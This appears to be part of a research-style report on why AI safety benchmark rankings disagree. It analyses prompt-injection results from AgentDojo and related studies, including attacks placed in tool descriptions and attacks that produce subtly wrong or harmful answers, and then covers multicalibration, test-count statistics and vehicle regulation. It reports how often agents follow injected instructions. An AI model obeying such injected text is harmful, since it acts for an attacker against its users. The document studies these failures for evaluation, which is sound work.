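| GLM-5.1 | 12% | 97% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 16% | 76% | 0% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Li and colleagues measured agreement with *Kendall's W*. To calculate it, rank n models on each of m tests and add up each model's ranks. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If there are no ties,

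W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order, because the rank totals are then as far apart as they can be. It is 0 if every model has the same total, which happens when good ranks on some tests exactly offset bad ranks on others. Unrelated rankings usually give a W above 0, with an average of 1/m for m tests, or 0.25 for four tests.

For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 (p = 0.94). This is less agreement than four unrelated rankings would show on average, and it implies that pairs of rankings are slightly opposed, with an average correlation of −0.2. The AgentDojo results may explain this. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 do well on the other three tests but apparently follow every hidden instruction in AgentDojo, while Grok 4.20 has the best AgentDojo score and the worst score on two of the other tests.

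### The AgentDojo column is probably inverted

The benchmark paper, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), attaches a "security function" to each attack, which checks "whether the attacker goal has been met". A positive result therefore means that the attack worked, and the *attack success rate* is the share of cases with a positive result. Li and colleagues calculated theirs as "1—security", which under this definition is the share of attacks that failed.

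Li and colleagues seem to have used a later version of the benchmark, so the definition doesn't quite settle the matter. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for that version, describes security as whether the agent "avoided executing the attacker's malicious goal" and then, in parentheses, as the attack success rate, which is the opposite. Subtracting from 1 was correct if the newer software records a success when the agent resists. If it kept the original meaning, the column is inverted, and the contradictory documentation could explain the error.

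Other tests of the same models and their successors point strongly to an inversion. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, attacked GPT-5.4 403 times through the information that tools return, using AgentDojo's tasks, and never succeeded. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, ran AgentDojo's standard attack goals on seven newer models and counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked:

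| Model tested by Li and colleagues | Published score | Score if inverted | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% for the same model (Sakib and colleagues) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55% | 45% | 42% for the same model (Sakib and colleagues) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 (Gong and colleagues) |
| GLM-5.1 | 97% | 3% | 4.4% for GLM-5.3 (Gong and colleagues) |
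| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 3% | 1.5% for Kimi K3 (Gong and colleagues) |

The last three rows are weaker evidence than they look. Gong and colleagues inserted bare instructions, but in the original experiments by Debenedetti and colleagues, the success rate against GPT-4o ranged from 4% to 58% depending on the attack's wording. Newer models may also have better defenses. The first two rows are more convincing because they concern the same models and because the attack used by Sakib and colleagues was strong enough to succeed 55% of the time against another model, GPT-4.1.

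It would also be surprising if every attack succeeded. Some of AgentDojo's attack goals take many steps, and in 2024 GPT-4o never completed one in the travel suite that combined two unrelated malicious actions. On the newer version of AgentDojo, Inspect Evals reports attack success rates of 31% for GPT-4o and 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the published column were right, Claude Opus 4.6 would be about twelve times as vulnerable as the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

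Li and colleagues attribute the three perfect scores to capable models that follow every instruction they see. As support, they note that models rank similarly in four of AgentDojo's workspaces, such as banking and travel. But this similarity doesn't show that the order is correct, because the rankings would be just as similar if all of them were reversed.

The column is therefore very probably inverted. Li and colleagues' scoring code and logs could settle the question completely.

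### How much agreement remains after the correction

The published scores, rounded as in the table, give a W of 0.19 instead of 0.10 with the standard correction for ties. Inverting the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56. Unrelated rankings would agree this closely only about 1% of the time, so the claim that the four benchmarks have nothing in common would no longer hold.

Inverting the column would also change the correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench from −0.53 to +0.53. Li and colleagues interpreted the negative correlation as a sign that resisting attackers and respecting constraints could be separate properties. A positive correlation would mean that models that resist injected instructions also tend to break fewer constraints. Neither correlation is statistically significant after correction for the six benchmark pairs compared.

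But the new agreement depends heavily on one model. With the column inverted, Grok 4.20 scores worst of the eleven models on all four tests. The other ten all score 0% on InjecAgent, so that test can't rank them once Grok 4.20 is left out. For those ten models, W across the remaining three tests is 0.48, compared with an average of 0.33 for three unrelated rankings, and chance would produce at least this much agreement about one time in six. The corrected data show that one model is unusually unsafe in every category, but they provide little evidence about whether the benchmarks agree on the rest.

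The two injection tests rank some models differently even after the correction. Grok 4.20 would follow 60% of the hidden instructions in AgentDojo and 2% in InjecAgent, while Llama 4 Maverick would follow 8% in AgentDojo and 42% in InjecAgent. Grouping both benchmarks under "prompt injection" hides this difference.

### Harmful tasks against broken constraints

The doubt about AgentDojo doesn't affect the AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench columns. Of the 55 pairs that the eleven models form, 19 swap order between these two benchmarks. In each of the other 36, one model does at least as well as the other on both, so no weighting of the two benchmarks can rank it below the other.

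Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 are one of the pairs that swap:

| Model | Harmful tasks (95% confidence interval) | Broken constraints (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% (2% to 16%) | 45% (35% to 56%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% (11% to 33%) | 30% (21% to 41%) |

Let w be the weight on harmful tasks, so that broken constraints get 1 − w. Gemini has the lower overall score if

0.06w + 0.45(1 − w) < 0.20w + 0.30(1 − w)

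This simplifies to 0.15 < 0.29w, so w must be above 52%. With equal weights the models are nearly tied, at 25.5% for Gemini and 25.0% for Kimi. If harmful tasks get 70% of the weight, Gemini leads, with 17.7% against Kimi's 23.0%.

An evaluator who averages all available benchmarks leaves the choice of category weights to the people who write them. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues catalogued, four mainly test harmful requests from users and eight test pressure from the task itself, as ODCV-Bench does. Weighting the two categories in that proportion would give harmful requests a third of the total, and Kimi would lead, 26.7% to 32.0%.

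The four rates are far from exact because they come from small samples. AgentHarm's figures come from 50 tasks per model, so Gemini's 6% is three tasks and Kimi's 20% is ten. ODCV-Bench has up to 80 runs per model. A rough calculation that treats every run as independent shows that the weight at which the two models tie could be anywhere from about 1% to 93%, so with almost any choice of weights, an evaluator could not tell which model was safer. With ten times as many runs and the same rates, the range would narrow to between 41% and 62%, and the choice of weights would clearly decide the ranking.

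Some pairs of models are easier to judge. Claude Opus 4.6 matches Gemini on harmful tasks and breaks constraints 12% of the time, compared with Gemini's 45%, a gap much too large to be due to chance. A buyer who cares about these two risks can prefer Claude without deciding how much each one matters.

The weighted score is also hard to interpret because the two benchmarks were judged differently. GPT-5.4 judged the AgentHarm responses, including its own. A panel of four models judged ODCV-Bench and counted only violations above a certain severity. A stricter panel would raise most models' figures in the second column and change the weight at which Gemini and Kimi tie, even if neither model behaved differently.

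### The same attack in two places

Li and colleagues' four benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and scoring as well as in the risk they test, so a change in ranking between two of them could come from any of these differences. Sakib and colleagues gave thirteen models the same tasks and the same injected text, and varied only whether the text appeared in a tool's output or in the description of what the tool does. Most injection tests use only tool outputs.

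| Model | Attack success, tool outputs | Attack success, tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%, 95% confidence interval 40% to 53%) swapped order when the text moved between tool outputs and tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about how models rank on tool descriptions from how they rank on tool outputs. The share of pairs that swapped ranged from 38% for travel tasks to 58% for office tasks.

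This is much better evidence than the four-benchmark comparison that rankings depend on the category, although it covers attacks in only two places and mainly one style of attack.

A test that uses only tool outputs gives tool descriptions a weight of zero. Sakib and colleagues considered an evaluator who passes any model with a success rate of 10% or less on tool outputs. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash would pass, and both would exceed 10% on tool descriptions. The omission matters less for most models. Using the higher of a model's two rates instead of its tool-output rate adds an average of 9.1 percentage points, but the median increase is only 1.4.

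The order of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 depends on how an evaluator weights the two places. Gemini 3 Flash is safer if tool outputs make up more than 60% of attacks, and otherwise GPT-4.1 is safer. Weights based on past attacks would be unreliable, however, because an attacker who knows that a model is weak against one kind of attack will use that kind more. The worst-category rule is therefore better when attackers can choose their approach. It ranks GPT-5.4 first at 29%, GPT-4.1 second at 55% and Gemini 3 Flash last at 75%.

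An evaluator with a limited budget can partly predict which place will be weaker. Sakib and colleagues used three of AgentDojo's suites to predict each model's weaker place in the fourth, and were right in 40 of 52 cases (77%). The average success rate was 44.0% when they tested only the predicted place, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 46.5% for the weaker place in each case. With only thirteen models, the confidence interval for the gain over tool outputs alone runs from −1.5 to 18.2 points, so the method may not help with other models.

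### Defenses that help in one category

The same problem affects tests of defenses. Sakib and colleagues tested one defense, repeating the user's request to the agent, on three models and the banking tasks. Attacks through tool outputs fell from 18.1% to 10.4%, but attacks through tool descriptions rose from 51.1% to 54.6%. The average of the two fell from 34.6% to 32.5%, which looks like a small improvement.

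This is cancellation, in which a gain in one category hides a loss in another. Giving every model the same test rules out Simpson's paradox, but cancellation can still occur, and evaluators can find it only by publishing each category's result.

A second defense, which limited the tools available to the agents, stopped every attack in both places. But with this defense the agents completed only 27% of their ordinary tasks, down from 65%, so a score that left out usefulness would make it look perfect.

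A model can look safe because it is incompetent. In the 2024 tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, Command R+ had the lowest attack success rate of ten models, at 1%, but it completed only 25% of ordinary tasks. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they tried. Of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' catalogue, 24 don't measure performance on ordinary tasks, so their results can't show whether an agent is careful or incompetent.

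### Attacks that resemble the user's request

Rankings don't always change this much. Gong and colleagues varied what the attacker wants instead of where the attack appears. In standard attacks, the attacker tries to get something unrelated to the user's request, such as an advertisement in the middle of an answer. The attacker in the new attacks wants a response that looks normal but contains an error or something harmful. If a user asks for an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, the altered version might give the time as 11 a.m. or include the organizer's private phone number.

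The models did much worse on the new attacks. These are the shares of 1,399 language tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing documents, on which at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Unrelated goal | Incorrect answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
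| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

An evaluator who used only the standard attacks would see six of the seven models below 4% and might conclude that they were safe. The gap was widest in code completion, where GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every standard attack but gave the attacker's incorrect answer on 57% of tasks.

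The ranking is more stable. Only three of the 21 pairs of models swap order between the unrelated goals and the incorrect answers, and all three involve Claude Opus 5. One swap matters to a buyer because GPT-5.6 Sol looks safer than Claude Opus 5 on the standard attacks, by 0.4% to 2.4%, but is much less safe on both kinds of new attack.

Gong and colleagues emphasize that the models also rank differently under the two new kinds of attack, with Gemini 3.7 Flash safest against incorrect answers and Claude Opus 5 safest against harmful ones. The published rates do show this, but Claude's lead on harmful answers is only 0.2 percentage points, or about three tasks out of 1,399. The automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 7% of the harmful cases they checked, so this lead is too small to show which model is safer. Even if the lead were real, Claude would have the lower combined rate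 only if harmful answers carried about 98% of the weight. Counting how many pairs of models switch order gives this pair the same weight as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1, whose rates differ by tens of percentage points in opposite directions.

### When models face different mixes

Models compared on the same benchmark don't always take the same test, even when the benchmark's items are fixed, though the comparisons so far have treated them as if they did. In Sakib and colleagues' study, eight models faced 175 attacks through tool outputs and five faced 403. The Slack suite, which covers an office messaging service and is the easiest to attack, made up 14% of the shorter test and 26% of the longer one.

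GPT-4o took the shorter test:

| Suite | Attacks in the shorter test | Attacks in the longer test | GPT-4o's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 45 | 144 | 55.6% |
| Slack | 25 | 105 | 92.0% |
| Travel | 35 | 42 | 45.7% |
| Workspace | 70 | 112 | 20.0% |

GPT-4o's pooled rate is 78 of 175, or 44.6%. With the same rate in each suite, it would have scored 54.1% on the longer test. A model whose rate was five points lower than GPT-4o's in every suite would score 49.1% on the longer test and so look less safe than GPT-4o, which would be a strict Simpson's paradox. Sakib and colleagues avoid this in their rankings by giving each suite a quarter of the weight, regardless of how many attacks it contains.

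The comparison by Li and colleagues may have a similar flaw. Only five of their twelve models completed AgentDojo's fifth workspace, so the averages for the other seven presumably cover four workspaces. If the fifth workspace is harder than the other four, the models that completed it are at a disadvantage.

An agent's behavior can also change the mix of attacks it is tested on. In their tests on agents, Gong and colleagues excluded an attack if the agent never opened the message or file that would have contained it. This is reasonable, because an agent can't resist an attack it never saw. But an agent that opens more messages and files then faces more attacks, and possibly different ones, than an agent that opens few. Calculating a rate for each suite and weighting the suites equally for every model would remove part of this difference, but not the differences between attacks within a suite.

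The mix of categories could differ much more between models in public contests to break their safeguards, because participants choose what to try. Suppose model A complies with 1% of requests about weapons and 10% of requests for private data, while model B complies with 2% and 12%. Participants soon find that A almost never helps with weapons, so they make 80% of their attempts against it on private data. They divide their attempts against B equally between the two categories. A's pooled rate is 8.2% and B's is 7.0%, so A looks less safe even though it does better in both categories. The better a model resists one kind of request, the more its attackers move to others, which raises its pooled rate. If organizers publish the number of attempts and successes for each model and category, readers can correct for this by standardizing the rates.

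## Checking many overlapping groups instead of one set of categories

Even if an evaluator publishes the failure rate for every category, readers can miss a failure that occurs only where two categories overlap. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that accepts all black men and all white women and rejects everyone else. If the four groups are equally large, the program accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair by race and by gender even though it rejects every black woman and every white man.

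The same can happen in a safety test. Suppose a language model faces 1,000 harmful requests in each of nine combinations of language and topic. These invented figures are the shares it answers unsafely:

| | Self-harm | Fraud | Weapons | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7% | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 1% | 5% |
| Hindi | 1% | 1% | 13% | 5% |
| All languages | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

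An evaluator who sorted the requests by language or by topic would find 5% in every group. If the limit is 8%, the model passes either way, even though it fails on Hindi requests about weapons. Real results would rarely balance this exactly, but even partial cancellation can hide a dangerous combination by keeping the averages for its language and topic under the limit.

An evaluator can check many overlapping groups at once instead of looking for the single right taxonomy. The number of groups grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues also point out that nobody can demand good results for every conceivable group, because the cases a system got wrong are a group with a failure rate of 100%. The evaluator therefore has to define the groups by features of the cases, such as language or topic, and not by the results.

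This problem also occurs in real data. The follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), trained classifiers on four data sets and required them to be fair on each protected attribute separately. Substantial unfairness remained in groups defined by combinations of attributes.

### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applies overlapping groups to risk forecasts. A forecaster here is a program that gives each case a probability of failure. It is *calibrated* if, among the cases it gives a 5% risk, about 5% fail. It is *multicalibrated* if this holds within every group in a chosen collection, such as all languages, all topics and all combinations of the two.

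Let C be the collection of groups, and let y be 1 if a case fails and 0 if it does not. A forecaster is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group S in C and every forecast value v,

|average of y among members of S with forecast v − v| ≤ α

(The original definition uses each case's underlying probability instead of y, and lets a small fraction of each group be exempt, because some forecast values may apply to very few cases.)

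The condition covers each forecast value separately because a group's average forecast can be right while the individual forecasts are bad. For example, if every member of a group has a 50% risk, a forecaster that gives half of them 0% and the other half 100% has the correct average.

Calibration on large groups alone is also too weak. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a bank that assigns the same low chance of repayment to everyone in a poor community. If that number matches the community's average repayment rate, the forecasts are calibrated for the community but far too low for the residents who would reliably repay. Adding those residents to the collection as a group exposes the error, if the bank's data can identify them.

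### How the algorithm corrects a forecast

The algorithm starts with any forecaster and looks for a group in which cases with the same forecast fail more or less often than predicted. It replaces the forecast for those cases with their observed failure rate and searches again. It stops when every remaining gap is within the tolerance.

Take a forecaster that gives every request in the table a 5% risk. It is calibrated for all three languages and all three topics, so a check of those six groups would find nothing wrong. With the nine combinations added to the collection, and a tolerance of one percentage point, the corrections could go as follows:

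| Cases corrected | Old forecast | New forecast | Fall in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi requests about weapons | 5% | 13% | 0.00071 |
| Hindi requests still at 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.00036 |
| Weapons requests still at 5% | 5% | 1% | 0.00036 |
| English requests still at 5% | 5% | 7% | 0.00009 |
| Spanish requests still at 5% | 5% | 7% | 0.00009 |

After five corrections, the forecasts match all nine rates. Only the first correction needed a combination of language and topic. Errors within Hindi and within weapons had been cancelling each other out, so correcting one exposed the others.

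The last column explains why the process must end. The mean squared error is the average of (forecast − y)² over all cases. If the algorithm changes the forecast from v to the observed rate u for a share μ of the cases, this error falls by exactly

μ(u − v)²

The first correction covers a ninth of the cases and closes a gap of 8 points, so the error falls by 0.08² ÷ 9 = 0.00071. If the algorithm corrects only gaps larger than α, in sets that hold at least a share μ of the cases, every correction lowers the error by more than μα². The error can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. In this example, the error starts at 0.0475, so the algorithm can make at most about 4,300 corrections.

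The total error falls by only 3%, from 0.0475 to 0.0459, even though the forecast for Hindi requests about weapons more than doubles. Someone who judged the forecaster by its overall accuracy would hardly notice the improvement.

Every correction in multicalibration reduces the error, so making predictions more reliable within groups doesn't make them less accurate overall. Other standards can reduce overall accuracy. For example, Kearns and colleagues required a classifier to have equal rates of false alarms across groups when predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. Removing all the unfairness they could detect raised the classifier's error rate from about 12% to 21%.

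With real data, the algorithm sees only a sample of cases and chooses what to correct after looking at the results, so it can mistake chance patterns for real ones, as in the aspirin researchers' result for Gemini and Libra. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guard against this by adding random noise to the algorithm's answers, so that the corrections also hold for new cases. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups need about twice as much as a thousand. But in their formula, halving the tolerance multiplies the data needed by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by almost 3.

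### Hidden errors in a language model's answers

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real case of cancellation. The researchers forecast whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct, and first calibrated the forecasts by topic. For computer security questions with forecasts between 70% and 80%, the average forecast was 76.1% and the model answered 74.7% correctly, so the forecasts looked well calibrated.

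They then divided the same answers by the model's written reasoning. When the reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50.0% of the model's final answers were correct, although the average forecast was 75.6%. The other answers were correct 90.6% of the time, with an average forecast of 76.4%. There were only about 87 answers, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration, but a 40-point difference is too large to attribute to chance alone.

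The wider results are better evidence. On four sets of questions, adding groups based on reasoning reduced the squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibrating by topic alone. The method also improved forecasts of whether a response was unsafe. Calibrating by reasoning alone even made the forecasts more reliable within topics, so grouping answers by reasoning was also useful, and sometimes better than grouping them by topic.

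### When two forecasters disagree

Two forecasters can both match the observed rates in every group that anyone has checked and still disagree about many individual cases, which looks like the reference class problem on a large scale. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that we can choose between the forecasters by testing their predictions on groups defined by where they disagree.

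Suppose forecasters A and B estimate the risk of failure for 10,000 requests, and their estimates differ by more than 5 percentage points on 1,000 of them. A gives the lower estimate on 700 of these, averaging 4% against B's 12%, and the higher estimate on the other 300. An evaluator can run the system on the 700 requests and count the failures. If there are about 84 (12%), A is wrong about this group, and if there are about 28 (4%), B is wrong. If there are 56 (8%), both are wrong by 4 points. Any other result would be more than 4 points from at least one of the forecasts.

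The general argument has the same steps. Suppose the forecasters differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of all cases. If we split those cases by which forecaster gives the higher risk, at least one of the two groups contains at least a share ε/2 of all cases. Within that group, the average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one of them is more than ε/2 away from the true failure rate. Correcting that forecaster's predictions for the group lowers their squared error, and the two forecasters are then compared again.

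Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proved that this process ends quickly and that the two resulting forecasters differ by more than ε on at most a share ε of cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that it would take about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases if ε is 5% and the forecasters are reasonably accurate initially. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only the rough scale.

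This is useful when a developer and a regulator have different estimates of a system's risk. They can test the system on the cases where their forecasts differ most, without having to agree on whose categories are better. At least one of the forecasts will then have to change.

The developer and the regulator still have to agree on which cases to sample. If the developer draws requests from ordinary use and the regulator draws them from attacks, their forecasts can differ because they cover different mixes of requests. The procedure also allows disagreement on a share ε of cases, and with ε at 5%, those cases could include every request about weapons. Reducing ε to 0.1% would raise the estimated number of cases needed from 34,000 to about 30 billion. A version with separate limits for the size and the frequency of disagreements would need fewer, but settling disagreements about rare requests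 would still take many cases.

Two forecasters can also agree and both be inaccurate. If both gave every request in the table a 5% risk, they would agree completely, but both would misjudge the risk of Hindi requests about weapons.

### What remains open about a single case

Roth and Tolbert accept that their argument doesn't settle the probability for one individual. They discuss a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on the former Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians, and nobody has data on other Canadian former Scouts.

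Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but the total happened to be only ten people, so somebody must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. If 20 people had paid, these counts would not be enough to work out the answer, and more computation would not help.

The same applies to one unusual request or one unfamiliar junction. A multicalibrated forecaster's predictions are reliable on average for the groups in the collection, but a different forecaster could be just as reliable overall and give this case a very different number. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that someone refused a loan by one model has reason to object if an equally accurate model would have approved it.

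*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because probabilities are constructed by models. On this view, no single probability is the correct one for Alfred. That may be right, but someone deciding whether to release a system still has to choose which model to rely on.

### How many clean tests each group needs

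All of these methods need enough tests in each group. Safety tests often find no failures, which is easy to mistake for proof that failures are very rare.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty clean tests therefore still allow a failure rate of about 10%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 299 clean tests to rule out a rate of 1%, 2,995 to rule out 0.1% and 29,956 to rule out 0.01%.

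The bound applies to each group separately, so dividing a test suite weakens what it shows about each part. The third column below assumes 3,000 clean tests, divided equally:

| Groups | Tests in each | Upper bound in each | Total tests to rule out 1% in each | Total tests to rule out 0.1% in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (whole suite) | 3,000 | 0.1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 12 hazards | 250 | 1.2% | 3,588 | 35,940 |
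| 12 hazards × 5 languages | 50 | 5.8% | 17,940 | 179,700 |
| The same × short or long conversations | 25 | 11.3% | 35,880 | 359,400 |

Checking overlapping groups takes fewer tests than this may suggest, because one test counts toward several groups. A suite with 299 tests for each combination of hazard and language also has 1,495 for each hazard and 3,588 for each language. The smallest combinations determine how many tests the suite needs, and the larger groups require no additional ones.

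Having many groups also creates more chances for a bad one to pass by luck. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 120 groups in the last row, about six would show no failures in 299 tests. To keep the chance of even one such error below 5%, an evaluator would need 775 tests per group, or 93,000 in total.

These counts are valid only if the tests are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same prompt. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each prompt and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, 299 tests are equivalent to about 157 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

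Repeating a prompt only a few times has a similar problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts, while a few pairs caused most of the failures. Three attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63% on that prompt.

### Rare harms, missing features and dangerous systems

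Multicalibration is least helpful for the rarest harms. If a group's true failure rate is 0.1%, 1,000 tests will produce one failure on average, and none 37% of the time. The tolerance is also a fixed number of percentage points. With a tolerance of one point, a forecaster could predict zero risk for every request about biological weapons and count as calibrated even if the model answered 0.9% of them unsafely.

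Kearns and colleagues' fairness measure has the same weakness, because it multiplies the gap in a group by the group's size. A 50-point gap in 1% of cases counts the same as a 1-point gap in half of them. The weighting protects against false alarms in small samples, but a safety evaluator may care most about a small group. The evaluator can partly correct for this by including more tests from the groups where a failure would do the most harm.

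More skillful tests can also help. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign would cut the odds that the model was unsafe by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence from ordinary prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the evaluator were trying to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. However, the 90% and 10% are hypothetical, and an evaluator would have to measure the real rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A campaign also counts as only one test, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts in it, each based on the last.

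Someone still has to choose the features and the collection of groups. No combination of the labels in the chest X-ray data would have picked out the patients without drains. Fedorova and colleagues wrote the questions used to sort the model's reasoning, and another language model answered them. A larger collection is less likely to miss an important group but is harder to search. Kearns and colleagues show that even checking a classifier for unfair groups is computationally hard in the worst case, although ordinary machine-learning methods worked well on their data.

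The forecasts also need test cases that resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. The benchmark prompts are meant to imitate attacks, and this comparison does not show that they differ from real attacks. Even so, finding no failures on one set of requests puts no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is reason to think the model treats them alike. If the two sets differ only in their mix of known groups, standardizing the forecasts to the new mix is enough.

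A calibrated forecast of failure doesn't make the system safer. A forecaster may correctly give Hindi requests about weapons a 13% risk, but somebody still has to fix the model, withhold the risky answers or decide against releasing it. If the developer in the original example blocked all Hindi requests about weapons, failures would fall from 450 in 9,000 requests to 320, but the other eight combinations would be as dangerous as before.

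## Who writes the categories for cars, medicines and language models

A calibrated forecast is only as good as the list of categories it uses. For a driverless car, it is mostly the developer who writes that list, and for a medicine it is mostly the company that wants to sell it. For a language model, it may be a committee, a team of academics or the developer. Timing also matters, because people who choose categories after seeing the results can pick the ones that make the system look good.

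### Driverless cars in the United States

No federal agency approves a driverless system before it goes on the road. The developer declares the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions the system is designed to drive in, chooses the scenarios and decides what counts as passing. States can add their own limits, as California did with freeways.

NHTSA has no standard for how well a car must drive itself. It began work on one on March 10, 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The agency expects to name the driving skills a system needs and a repeatable test for each, which would amount to a federal scenario taxonomy. It scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026, so a binding standard is probably years away. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped a proposed voluntary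 program for evaluating driverless vehicles in June.

NHTSA has much more control over cars without a steering wheel. These cars break safety standards written for human drivers, so their makers need an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions to it. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* that on July 30, 2026, NHTSA exempted Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, from eight standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* lists some of the conditions. Zoox can't operate in adverse weather or carry children under eight without an adult. Each month, it must report traffic citations, lane departures and disengagements of the driving system. NHTSA can change the conditions, withdraw permission or order every vehicle to stop.

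Waymo's cars have ordinary controls, so Waymo needed no such exemption. NHTSA can therefore ban driving in bad weather in advance for Zoox but not for Waymo, even though a steering wheel makes no difference to how an empty car handles rain. It can investigate Waymo after something goes wrong and seek a recall. If police ticketed a Zoox for passing a stopped school bus, the ticket would go into the company's next monthly report, but Waymo's crash reports don't cover an illegal pass that causes no crash.

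NHTSA granted the exemption without concluding that Zoox drives safely. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceed the performance required of an ordinary car, but that the agency still wants to make sure the automated driving works properly. It plans to expand or restrict the permitted operations as the software changes. This is a sensible way to supervise a new technology, but crash rates from before and after such a change can be compared only if the company reports both by the same categories.

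### Europe and the United Nations

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority before it can sell a driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows three uses: driving within a set area, driving a set route between two hubs, and valet parking. The manufacturer describes the conditions the vehicle is designed to operate in (its operational design domain, or ODD) and submits its choice of scenarios, including ordinary traffic, critical situations and equipment failures. The authority assesses the evidence and can refuse approval. Member states can still restrict where approved vehicles operate.

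The regulation also defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk is higher than it would be with human drivers providing a similar service in similar situations inside the ODD. That excludes comparisons like Tesla's with the average American car on all roads. Because the definition refers to overall risk, a gain in one situation could offset a loss in another, which Koopman objects to. However, manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, so an authority could still reject a system for one bad category.

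The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) divides the work more clearly, but only for valet parking, in which a car parks itself, empty or occupied, at up to 30 km/h. The regulation lists the basic tests, the manufacturer selects those relevant to its ODD, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand more scenarios. In return, manufacturers can sell these systems in unlimited numbers, while the other two uses remain capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year.

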